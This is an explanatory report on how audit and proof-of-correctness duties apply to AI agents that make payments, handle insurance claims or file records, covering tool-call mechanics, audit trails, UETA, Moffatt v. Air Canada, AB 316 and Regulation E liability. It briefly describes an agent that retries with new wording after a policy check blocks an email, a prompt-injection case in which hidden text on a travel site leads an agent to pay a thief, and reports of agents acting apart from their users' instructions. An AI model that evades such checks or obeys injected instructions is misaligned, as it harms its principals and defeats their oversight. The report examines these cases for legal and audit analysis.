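# Audit obligations for AI agents that take consequential actions

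## What AI agents do when they act, and what an audit obligation is

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a payment interface, a claims database or a tax office's filing portal. The model is the same kind of program that answers questions in a chatbot, but the tools let it change things outside the conversation. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, says that agents differ from earlier generative AI in that "they can act" (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

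Much of what AI agents do, such as searching, reading and summarising, changes nothing for anyone. A consequential action changes someone's money, rights, legal position or official record. Examples include paying an invoice, rejecting an insurance claim and submitting a tax return. People and companies have long had to answer for such actions. A finance department may have to show its auditor that someone with authority approved a payment, and an insurer may have to show a customer which policy clause ruled out a claim. A correctness obligation is a duty to get an action right and to be able to show someone entitled to ask that it was right. The audit obligation is the second part of that duty.

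These duties developed around people who sign, click and file, and leave traces when they do. An agent leaves different traces, and more parties hold them. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the agent under its own authority. The provider is the company that builds or supplies the model or the agent. The principal is whoever the agent acts for. A bank that runs an agent in its own back office is both deployer and principal. A customer who lets the bank's agent buy something on her card is also a principal, but she probably holds none of the records.

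### How a tool call works

A language model produces text. To make it act, a developer sends it a list of tools along with the task, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle that follows. With an invoice as the example, it runs like this:

1. The deployer's application sends the model an instruction ("pay the approved invoices due this week") and the list of tools.
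2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs: this payee, this amount, this account.
3. The application reads the request and carries it out, here by calling the bank's payment interface.
4. The result, perhaps a confirmation number or an error message, goes back to the model together with the conversation so far.
5. The model asks for another tool or finishes.

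Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software moves the money at step 3. Between the model's request and its execution, the application can compare the amount with a limit, hold the payment for a person to review, or record the request. The cycle works without any of this, so a check or record exists only if the deployer built one.

For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operations on its own servers, where the deployer can't observe them, and may run several before the deployer's application receives an answer. The answer lists what ran and what came back, but this account is written by the provider's systems, not the deployer's. The bank also keeps its own record of the payment, so the history of a single invoice is divided among the deployer, Anthropic and the bank.

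The model receives only a tool's description and the result the tool returns. If the payment interface reports success and the transfer bounces an hour later, the agent's closing message will still state that the payment was made. The bank's records are therefore better evidence than that message of what happened to the money.

With a chatbot, by contrast, a person takes the action. Suppose an accounts clerk asks a chatbot to draft a payment instruction for a supplier, and the draft has a wrong digit in the account number. No money moves until the clerk copies the text into the bank's website, logs in and confirms. By doing so, she adopts the text as her own and leaves a record of her login, the time, her confirmation and perhaps a colleague's second signature. If the money goes to the wrong account, an investigator can start by asking her what she saw and why she confirmed the payment.

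When a clerk clicks to approve a payment, she has a chance to catch an error, such as a wrong digit in the account number. The click also ties the payment to a person with authority to make it. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating an act as the act of a particular person or organisation. The record of the click shows that the clerk accepted responsibility for the payment, but not that she checked it, since she may have clicked without reading. If an agent has the payment tool instead, the wrong digit goes straight to the bank. The bank's record shows a valid credential and an amount within the limit, but possibly no human ever looked at the account number. Catching errors and establishing attribution then depend on an approval step somewhere in the software or on a mandate, which is a record, often digitally signed, of what the principal allowed the agent to do.

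Bengio and colleagues make the same point about errors when they write that agents can do more harm than other AI systems because "humans have fewer chances to intervene". Their list of hazards also includes consequential actions that nobody can trace, especially when several agents work together and it is unclear which one acted or on whose authority.

### Agents at work in 2026

How much of the human step is missing varies a good deal from one deployment to the next.

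Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a case study from May 2026, counts nearly 140 "digital employees" at BNY, the New York bank, each with its own login, employee number and human supervisor. One of them repairs cross-border payments with faulty addresses. It reads the vendor's address, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code, and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Work that took five or six minutes now takes under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%, though these figures come from Microsoft, which sells BNY much of the technology. Separate logins let the bank distinguish an agent's work from a clerk's, and the review means that a named person checks the correction before the payment is made.

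The human's role is less clear at the insurer Allianz. In July 2025 its Australian business launched Project Nemo, a system that handles claims for food spoiled in power cuts, mostly under 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from November 2025, follows one such claim through seven agents. They check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud and calculate a payout, and then an "audit agent" writes a summary for a human, who makes the payment decision. Allianz said then that payout decisions "are never automated". Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, describes the human role in these claims differently, saying that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. This could mean that a person still approves every payout, or that agents pay the easy claims by themselves and people decide only the refusals. An auditor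 would have to establish which is true before auditing the system.

Some agents in finance departments already make payments themselves. Melio, an American payments company, runs agents that log into suppliers' billing systems, pay by the method the supplier prefers and send back the remittance details. It reports more than 30,000 payments so far, at an annual rate of over $100 million, which is about a third of one percent of the $30 billion a year that passes through the company. A Melio executive promises buyers "full auditability", but the announcement does not describe what records the agents keep. Suppliers' systems have begun to check agents too. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026), published in November, the payments company Billtrust verifies the agent of another firm, BILL, before admitting it to a supplier portal. In a survey of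 2,474 small and mid-size businesses included in the same article, 31% wanted AI from their bank to track bills, but only 21% wanted it to pay them.

Banks are warier of other parties' agents than of their own. In March 2026, Santander (2026) announced with Mastercard what it called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent, made within preset limits. This was a pilot in a controlled environment, not a commercial rollout. In June, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported two industry leaders' view that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. By October, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four of the biggest American banks were turning away agents that arrived with a customer's login. Such agents could view accounts but not move money on their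 own. A login is good evidence of who is acting when customers enter it themselves, but once they give it to software, it shows only that someone shared it with the software.

### Logs, audit trails and audit evidence

A log is a machine-made record of events. Almost every system keeps one, usually so that engineers can find faults. An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct an action and the authority behind it. For the invoice, the trail consists of the agent's payment request, the approval or mandate that covered it, the version of the rules in force that day and the bank's confirmation, linked by something like a common reference number. Audit evidence is broader and covers any information an auditor relies on to reach a conclusion, including things no agent's log contains, such as a delivery note or the supplier's answer to a letter.

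An audit trail needs enough detail to reconstruct what an agent did, which a log may not have. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026), a position paper, gives the example of an agent that queries a database. The log has an entry for the call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. Allianz and Anthropic are developing systems that log every decision, according to eWEEK's *Allianz Allies With Anthropic For AI-Fueled Insurance*. Logging every decision helps, but an outsider also needs to know which claim, policy wording and approval each decision belonged to.

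Nian and colleagues separate three words that people tend to use interchangeably:

- Accountability is what the other two serve. It exists when someone who examines the system's conduct can say whether it kept to the rules and, if it did not, who answers for that.
- Auditability belongs to the system itself. A system is auditable if it creates and keeps records full and reliable enough for such a finding, and if the examiner can get at them.
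- Auditing is the work of piecing together what happened from those records, comparing it with the rules and naming who was responsible.

Their running example shows the order in which auditability, auditing and accountability arise. A company's agent looks up customer records, calls an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained information the company should have kept private. Auditing begins with the complaint, but auditability depends on what the system recorded when the agent acted, because nobody can later record what it failed to capture. If the evidence exists, the audit results in accountability, meaning a finding on whether the email broke the company's data rule and who was responsible.

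Now suppose the agent had first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent retried with other wording, and a person approved the second attempt. If the record contains only the database query and the final email, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent was never blocked or got around the rule by retrying. Nian and colleagues therefore have an auditor ask five questions about any action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

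An audit record can lack the information needed to decide whether an agent followed a rule. Suppose a rule requires the user's approval before each use of a certain tool. If the record has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the rule was kept or broken, and more log entries of the same kind would not help. Nian and colleagues use this to argue that ordinary monitoring software is not enough. A dashboard of prompts and tool names may give an engineer everything needed to find a fault without showing who approved what.

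They also hold that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is close to true by definition in their sense of "accountable", but it is too strong as a claim about law, because a court can hold a company responsible without any log. The burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses if a disputed fact cannot be shown, exists partly for cases with bad records. A court may therefore hold a deployer responsible because it has no evidence.

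Their scheme is also narrower than a correctness obligation because it deals with rules that a machine can check, and an action can comply with those rules and still be wrong. For example, an agent could pay an approved invoice, under the limit and to the account on file, and leave a flawless trail, even though the invoice was forged. To show that the payment was correct, the deployer needs the purchase order and some proof that the goods arrived.

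### Who can ask

Five audiences may call for this evidence, for different purposes. Regulators check whether the firm followed the rules for its trade and kept the records and provided the supervision that those rules require. In brokerage, they already want agents' decisions on the record, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026). Auditors of company accounts check whether a transaction took place, with proper authority and at the right amount, and whether the company's internal controls (its procedures for preventing or detecting errors) would have caught a failure on any of these points. Customers want to know why this happened to their money or their claim, and how to have it put right. An insurer that covers the deployer against losses checks whether the policy covers the loss, and whether the deployer ran the safeguards it described when it bought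 the cover. Courts consider what each side can prove when its opponent has every reason to attack the records.

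## Which actions create a duty to prove correctness, and who must prove what

A duty to prove an action correct arises when the action changes someone else's position or when the law requires a person to vouch for it. An accounts-payable agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a day, but nobody will ever ask about most of them.

Moving property most clearly creates a duty to prove correctness. After a payment or refund, one party has less money and may want to know why. Deciding what a person is entitled to can matter just as much, even if no money moves. When an insurer refuses a claim, for example, the claimant loses a sum that the policy may have promised. A statement to a public authority, such as a tax return, makes the filer answerable for its truth. An entry in a company's books has a slower effect, through the lenders, shareholders and tax officials who rely on the accounts without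 seeing the underlying transactions.

Irreversibility creates no duty by itself, but it affects when the proof has to exist. A bookkeeper can cancel a wrong ledger entry with a second entry, so a check at the end of the month is soon enough. A bank transfer to a thief often can't be recovered after a few hours, so the check has to happen before the payment. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to step in before it is complete.

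The five audiences want different evidence about the same action. The table lists what each is most likely to ask for, mainly under American practice. A suspicious-activity report is a bank's confidential report to the authorities about a transaction that may involve crime.

| Action | Regulator or public authority | Auditor of the accounts | Customer or other party | Insurer | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
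| Payment | Sanctions and fraud checks | A real debt, an approval, the right amount | Proof that the money reached the payee | The safeguards that the deployer described when it bought cover | Who authorised it and who bears the loss |
| Refund | Compliance with consumer law | The original sale and a matching amount | How the firm worked out the sum | Whether the policy covers a run of wrong refunds | Whether the customer had a right to it |
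| Claim approval | Fair and prompt handling | Valid cover and a correct payout | Whether the sum matches the policy | For a reinsurer, proof that the claim fell within the policy | Little, unless the insurer sues to recover an overpayment |
| Claim denial | A proper investigation and a stated reason | Enough money set aside in case the denial fails | The clause and the facts behind the refusal | Whether poor handling exposed the deployer to a lawsuit | Whether the policy really excludes the claim |
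| Tax return | Records that support the figures | Agreement between the return and the accounts | For a tax preparer's client, what the client approved | The preparer's care, if the client sues | Whether the tax assessed is right |
| Suspicious-activity report | A complete report, filed on time | Working controls over reporting | Nothing, since the bank may not reveal the report | Very little, for the same reason | In a private lawsuit, the account records but not the report |
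| Ledger entry | Accurate books, if the company is listed | The document behind the entry and who posted it | Usually nothing | Books that establish the size of a loss | Books as evidence of a debt |

In the two insurance rows, a customer whose claim is denied has good reason to demand an explanation, but one who is overpaid will probably keep quiet. An agent can therefore keep overpaying claims until an auditor or reinsurer looks. The person most affected by a suspicious-activity report can't ask for an explanation at all, so the bank's supervisor is almost the only check.

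### Four things to prove, and one invoice

A dispute about an agent's action, whoever raises it, involves one or more of four questions: what the agent did, whose act it was, whether anyone had authorised it, and whether it was correct. Each question needs its own evidence, since answering one may not settle the others.

A distributor of machine parts runs an AI agent in accounts payable. The agent reads the invoice mailbox, updates the supplier file and pays approved invoices of up to $50,000 through the bank's payment interface. A regular supplier delivers parts and sends a genuine invoice for $48,200, which a manager approves. Four days later, a forged email that appears to come from the supplier's accounts office gives new bank details. The agent enters the new account in the supplier file and, on the due date, pays the $48,200 into it. The distributor's written procedure requires staff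 to telephone a supplier on a number already on file before changing its bank details, but nobody built that step into the agent's software. Three weeks later, the supplier asks when it will be paid.

**What the agent did** is the easy part to establish if the investigator looks for both the payment and the earlier tool call that changed the supplier's account on file. The payment record alone shows an approved invoice and a transfer to that account. The earlier change caused the damage, and a company that logs payments carefully but edits to supplier details poorly may be unable to find that change.

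The question of **whose act it was** applies to both the payment and the email. The distributor's software made the payment using the distributor's credentials. The email carried the supplier's name, but the supplier did not send it.

**Whether anyone had authorised it** is a harder question. The manager approved the invoice, and the amount was under the limit, but nobody had told the agent whether it could redirect a supplier's money based on an email. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with such gaps. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an assistant told only to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. That choice was probably within the assistant's implied authority, because authority extends to what an agent reasonably believes the principal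 wants.

Because a court can't usefully ask software what it believed, as it could ask a human assistant, it looks instead at what the deployer wrote and what its systems allowed. In the distributor's case these conflict. The agent had a tool for editing bank details, which suggests permission, but the written procedure required a telephone call first. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm caused by agents, discusses a comparable example in which an agent asked to arrange speaking access at Davos commits its user to a five-figure sponsorship. The paper argues that such a general request should not authorise a commitment of that size.

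**Whether the payment was right** depends on evidence that the agent never had. The invoice was genuine, the parts had arrived and the amount was correct, but the money went to a thief. The distributor's own records all agree, since the supplier file matches the email and the payment matches the file. The telephone call is meant to catch this error, which only the supplier could have exposed. The distributor could prove what happened, admit the payment as its own act, produce the manager's approval, and still owe the supplier $48,200.

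### Attribution when the actor is software

Under American law the software is not the distributor's agent, even though people might call it one in everyday speech. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, is not itself binding, but courts often follow it. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* cites the Restatement's comment that software can be neither a principal nor an agent. The Restatement classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

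Powell thinks agency law should recognise systems that are more autonomous as persons. The comment describes programs "at present", which he reads as leaving room for this. Desai and Riedl give two good reasons for caution. Agency rests on consent between two parties, and software can't consent. The law also disciplines human agents through the fear that they may lose their pay or become liable for the deal themselves if they exceed their authority, but a program has no pay to lose.

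Software wallets "can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do", as a law firm warns in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), but courts don't need to treat a machine as a person to hold its user responsible.

For electronic contracts, American states settled the basic point a generation ago. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law that takes effect when a state enacts it, and according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* every state except New York has done so. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Two of its sections matter most here:

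- Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments include the acts of the person's electronic agent, which they call a tool. Their example is a computer that sends a purchase order by itself when stock runs low.
- Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or looked at the terms. The intention that contract law requires comes from the way people programmed and used the machines.

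Together these sections generally prevent a company from escaping a contract by showing that no human saw it. Under Section 9, an attributed record's legal effect still depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law, so a company can accept that an order was its own and still argue mistake or fraud.

Section 9 also protects the supplier in the invoice case because the forged email was not the supplier's act. The comments expressly allow evidence of forgery to rebut an apparent attribution. A security procedure also counts as evidence, and the act's examples include a telephone call-back. If the distributor had called the number on file, it would have learned that the email was false.

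UETA excludes most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including the part on bank transfers, so it can help decide who sent the email but not whether the bank should have made the payment. Its comments attribute a record to "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 that was often a single company, but today the distributor operates the agent and another company built the model, and the comments don't settle which of them is responsible to the other. They do allow for software that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. An agent that reads an email and decides to edit a supplier file already seems to fit the words of that definition.

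Section 10 lets a person undo a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to correct it. The person must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. If the company's own agent makes the mistake, the company can undo the transaction under section 10 only if the other side skipped a security procedure that both had agreed to use and that would have caught the error. Otherwise, it must rely on its contract or the general law of mistake.

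*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) still sees a "legal attribution gap". It argues that for every act of an agent, the law must be able to identify the legal person behind it, that person's authority and capacity, and who is liable for any loss, with evidence that a court can rely on. These are sound questions, and they become difficult when one company's agent passes work to another's. But the paper also calls for answers as fast as agents act, and holds that existing legal processes supply none of them that fast. Only the record has to be made that quickly, and courts can judge the act later, as they have always done with the acts of clerks.

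### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a case about text

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

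The tribunal settled attribution in one paragraph. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's description of what the argument amounted to, though news reports later attributed it to the airline.

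The treatment of evidence is more useful for anyone who deploys an agent. Moffatt had to show that the claim was more likely true than not (the balance of probabilities), and had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way.

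Air Canada's chatbot only produced text, and Moffatt bought the tickets himself. His claim was therefore for negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that he had reasonably relied on a misleading statement. If an agent with a booking tool had instead bought full-fare tickets on his card, the issue would be whether he had authorised the purchase, rather than whether he had relied on a statement. He might also have no screenshot, which was the best evidence in the case, because a tool call leaves nothing on the customer's screen unless the deployer chooses to show it. The airline would hold nearly all the remaining evidence.

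A small-claims ruling from one province doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and this tribunal can accept evidence that a court would exclude. Its answer on attribution has still been influential outside the province.

### California's AB 316

California has put a similar answer into law. AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers both providers and deployers.

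The bill was partly a precaution. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators, found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence, and cited Moffatt as an attempt to use it. The briefing described the bill as preserving the principle that humans are responsible for the tools they use. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even where it was relevant to causation or to someone else's fault.

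The final text, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), largely meets that objection by letting defendants offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If the distributor sued its agent's provider in California, the provider could not argue that the model had acted on its own, but it could argue that the distributor gave the agent a tool for changing bank details and left out the call-back that the distributor's own procedure required.

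Foreseeability will be the difficult part. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) warned that learning systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeable harm. A defendant who can't argue "the AI did it by itself" may still argue that nobody could have expected the AI to do it. Judges will have to separate these two arguments, which will often rest on the same evidence.

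### Whether acting shifts the burden of proof

Whether a company's AI only talks or also acts mostly does not determine whether the legal burden of proof falls on the customer or the company.

To recover its $48,200, the supplier has to prove the contract, the delivery and the price. The distributor says it has paid, which a debtor in an American court generally has to prove, but it can prove only that it paid someone else. If it argues that the supplier's careless security let the thief in, it has to prove that too. These burdens would be the same if a clerk had entered the account number. AB 316 doesn't change them, because it removes a defense and the plaintiff still has to prove its case.

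The practical need for evidence grows when software replaces a human clerk. A clerk could testify that she noticed the new account, tried to call and got no answer. She would also owe her employer duties that produce evidence as she works. Kolt points out that agents in law must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that matter to the principal, and Desai and Riedl add that they must keep the principal's property separate and account for it. Software owes nobody these duties, so a deployer that wants the same information has to build the reporting in. If built well, this reporting may work better than a person's because, as Desai and Riedl note, software has little room to disobey a reporting requirement, unlike a person.

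*Acting with AI* goes further and treats the interaction log, with its timestamped inputs, outputs and tool calls, as the primary evidence in any dispute over harm caused by an agent. The log seems like the right evidence for what an agent did and which controls it met, but not for whether the money went to the right account. A thorough log can also hurt the company that keeps it, as the distributor's would by showing that no call-back took place.

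Some payment statutes expressly shift the burden of proof, and the European Union has done so for defective products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software and AI systems as products and which member states must write into national law by December 2026. If a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the producer must rebut the presumption. The presumption applies whether the system acted or only produced text. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission announced its withdrawal in February 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data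 but not for purely financial losses, so it would not help the distributor recover its $48,200.

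## Moving money: who must show that a payment was authorised

When an American consumer disputes an electronic payment, the bank normally has to prove that it was authorised. The rule comes from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978, which covers personal accounts and payments such as debit card purchases, transfers in a banking app and automatic debits. If the dispute goes to court, the bank must show either that the payment was authorised or that the law lets it charge the consumer part of the loss.

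Until recently, disputes over whether a payment was authorised were mostly about identity. The bank would show that someone had used the right password, and the customer would say it wasn't her. When an AI agent makes the payment, both sides may agree that the agent sent it but disagree about whether the customer had allowed it.

### How a consumer dispute runs

Most disputes never reach a court. Regulation E, the set of federal rules that puts the act into practice, gives the bank a timetable for resolving them:

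1. The customer reports the error, by phone or in writing, within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it.
2. The bank investigates and decides within 10 business days. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for a debit card purchase, if it puts the money back in her account while it investigates. It may hold back $50 of a transfer that it believes was unauthorised.
3. It tells her the result within three business days of finishing, and corrects any error within one business day of finding it.
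4. If it finds no error, it explains why in writing and, if she asks, gives her copies of the documents it relied on.

When an agent makes a payment, the documents in step 4 will probably show a valid login, a payee and an amount. The bank has no copy of the customer's instructions to the agent.

If the transfer was unauthorised, her share of the loss depends mainly on how fast she reported it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sets out three tiers for a lost or stolen card or login:

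- She bears at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft.
- She bears at most $500 if she takes longer but reports within 60 days of the statement.
- She has no limit on transfers made after those 60 days and before she reports.

In the two higher tiers, the bank also has to show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers. Suppose a customer learns on Monday that a thief has her card, and calls the bank on Friday. If the thief took $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she bears $500 of the loss. If the thief took $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she bears only $150, because a report by Wednesday would have prevented the loss of only the last $100.

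Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. If the unauthorised transfer didn't involve a lost or stolen card or login, the first two tiers don't apply, and she owes nothing for transfers within the 60 days.

All of this depends on the transfer being unauthorised. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if she gave that person an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account, the person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. In the official commentary's example, a relative or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and she is fully liable for the excess.

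So if a father lends his daughter a debit card to buy $40 of groceries and she spends $400, he has no claim against the bank. The bank still has the burden of proof, but it only has to show that he gave her the card, not what he told her to buy.

### Whether an AI agent counts as a person given the card

Neither regulators nor courts have ruled on whether the exception covers AI agents, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business newspaper Realtid.

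The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, thinks the exception may well apply. Its *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), written after a symposium with technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, warns that consumers who hand over a card or login may be liable for their agents' mistakes, though it also calls the act's application to agents uncertain. The banks have a good practical argument, because the customer chooses the agent, gives it a task and can switch it off, while the bank sees none of this. The exception's wording can also fit, at least when a company runs the agent on its own servers, because Regulation E counts organisations as persons. On this reading, the customer gave her login to the provider, and the provider went beyond her instructions.

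The opposing argument is that a program is not a person under the same definition, which covers only human beings and organisations. The commentary's examples are people whose judgement the consumer can assess, and courts have reason to read an exception to a consumer protection law narrowly. This argument is strongest when the agent runs on the consumer's own computer, because she may not have given her login to anyone.

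However, winning that argument may not help her. If the agent is merely her tool, no person other than the consumer made the transfer, so it does not meet the definition of an unauthorised transfer. She can recover from the bank only if the provider counts as the person who made the payment but not as a person to whom she gave her login, which is difficult to argue.

Her case is easier to make if she never gave the agent her login. Suppose her bank instead issues the agent a digital token with a $300 limit that only the agent can use. Regulation E describes an access device as something the consumer can use to start a transfer, so she has arguably not handed one over. If a fault then lets the provider's agent spend more than $300, the excess payment could be unauthorised.

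*New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026), a post by a lawyer who advises banks, raises two further arguments a customer might make. She might claim that the transfer was "incorrect", which is also an error under Regulation E, but a bank that sends exactly the amount instructed has probably not made an incorrect transfer. She might also argue that the provider tricked her into handing over her card details by promising that the agent wouldn't make such purchases. The commentary protects consumers when someone obtains their access device by fraud, but an ordinary malfunction isn't fraud unless the provider lied about what the agent could do.

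Lande also expects that the consumer will have to show she received no benefit. This seems to conflict with the EFTA, at least in court, because the act puts the burden of showing authorisation on the bank.

### A $300 ticket and a $3,000 payment

A customer asks an agent to buy a $300 plane ticket with money from her checking account, and $3,000 leaves the account. The bank's record would look much the same in each of the following cases.

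| Case | What happened | Her likely share of the $3,000 | What the dispute turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | The agent misread the fare page and bought a first-class seat from a real airline | All of it | Whether she gave the agent her login, and whether she had told the bank to stop its access |
| Hijacked | Hidden text on a travel site caused the agent to pay a thief | All of it, or between nothing and $50 | Whether the agent or the thief initiated the payment |
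| Stolen | A thief took her login from the provider's servers and made the payment himself | $50 if she reports promptly | Who used the login, and when she learned of the theft |

In the delegated case, she probably loses under either reading of the exception. She bears the excess if the provider counts as a person to whom she gave her login, and the payment is her own if the agent is a tool. The bank can also argue that she benefited, because she received a ticket, though not the one she wanted. Proof that she set a $300 limit may help her against the provider or the airline, but it doesn't help much against the bank. If she had told the bank at noon to stop accepting the agent's payments and the agent paid at three, the bank would bear the loss.

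The customer's position is clearest in the theft case, because she gave her login to the provider and not to the thief. If she learned of the theft only when she saw the payment, her two business days to report it start then. She could owe $500 if she learned of the theft on Monday, the thief paid himself on Thursday and she called on Friday.

The hard case is hijacking by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The bank can compare the agent to a daughter who borrowed her father's card and then fell for a scam. She made the payment, so her father bears the loss. The customer can answer that the thief made the payment, using the agent much as he might use a stolen password. The customer never gave the thief anything and got nothing in return. Nobody lost or stole her login, so she may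 not owe even the first $50.

I think the customer has the better argument here, since the exception covers people she chose to trust and she never chose the thief.

To make that argument, she needs the agent's log as evidence that the instruction came from the travel site, but the provider usually holds the log.

A consumer's protection also depends on the type of payment. Credit cards are covered by a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The big card networks go further and charge cardholders nothing for unauthorised transactions. They also let cardholders contest a purchase through a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower costs may send payments through newer systems, such as stablecoins, which may not offer the same protections.

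### The bank terms of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, several of the largest American banks answered this question in their terms or warned customers about agents. The dates and most of the details below come from Colliander, and the rest from The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026).

| Bank | Date | Position on outside AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October | Third parties may not log in with a customer's credentials. A customer who lets an agent in anyway takes on all risks and losses, including from unintended actions |
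| Bank of America | 27 October | Warned customers not to give their login details to AI agents |
| Citi | Week of 16 November | The customer counts as having approved the agent's transactions, and bears the loss even if the tool leaks her login or someone hacks it |
| PNC | Week of 16 November | Restricted transfers and payments by unauthorised AI tools |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | The customer counts as having made and approved the agent's transactions, even those beyond its authority, and must be able to prove that she revoked its access |

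Much of the coverage draws on an article that Wired published around 22 November. The Korea Daily summarises it, and Colliander takes several interviews from it. Some of the reporting predates Wired's. Colliander credits American Banker with breaking the Wells Fargo story and cites a TechCrunch article of 18 November for Citi's terms.

Wells Fargo's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says only that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes firmer language from the agreement's new Section 15, under which an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank doesn't monitor what agents do, and the customer bears the risk even if a prompt injection attack has manipulated the agent.

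The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated transactions by a customer's human delegates as authorised, including ones the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. The November terms apply much the same approach to software. JPMorgan Chase's website *Terms of use* similarly make users responsible for an agent that misreads their instructions or exceeds its authority. They also require agents to identify themselves and label their traffic, which would at least give the bank a record of when software was acting.

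### The banks' reasons, and who else might pay

The banks' main reason is that they often can't tell what they are dealing with. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, describes banks that struggle to tell agents from people, or a customer's agent from one that has gained access without permission. Some banks had tracked agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, although its spokesperson denied having seen "rogue" ones on its platforms.

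Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank would distinguish their activity from his, Pape reported. Another speaker at the same event, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant, said a bank needs to confirm that it has the right human and the right agent, that the agent had permission to act, and that the customer meant the agent to do what it did.

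Wells Fargo's spokesperson gave a similar reason for the revocation rule, saying that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. This is a fair reason to ask customers to notify the bank, but it doesn't explain why they should bear the loss when someone hacks the agent.

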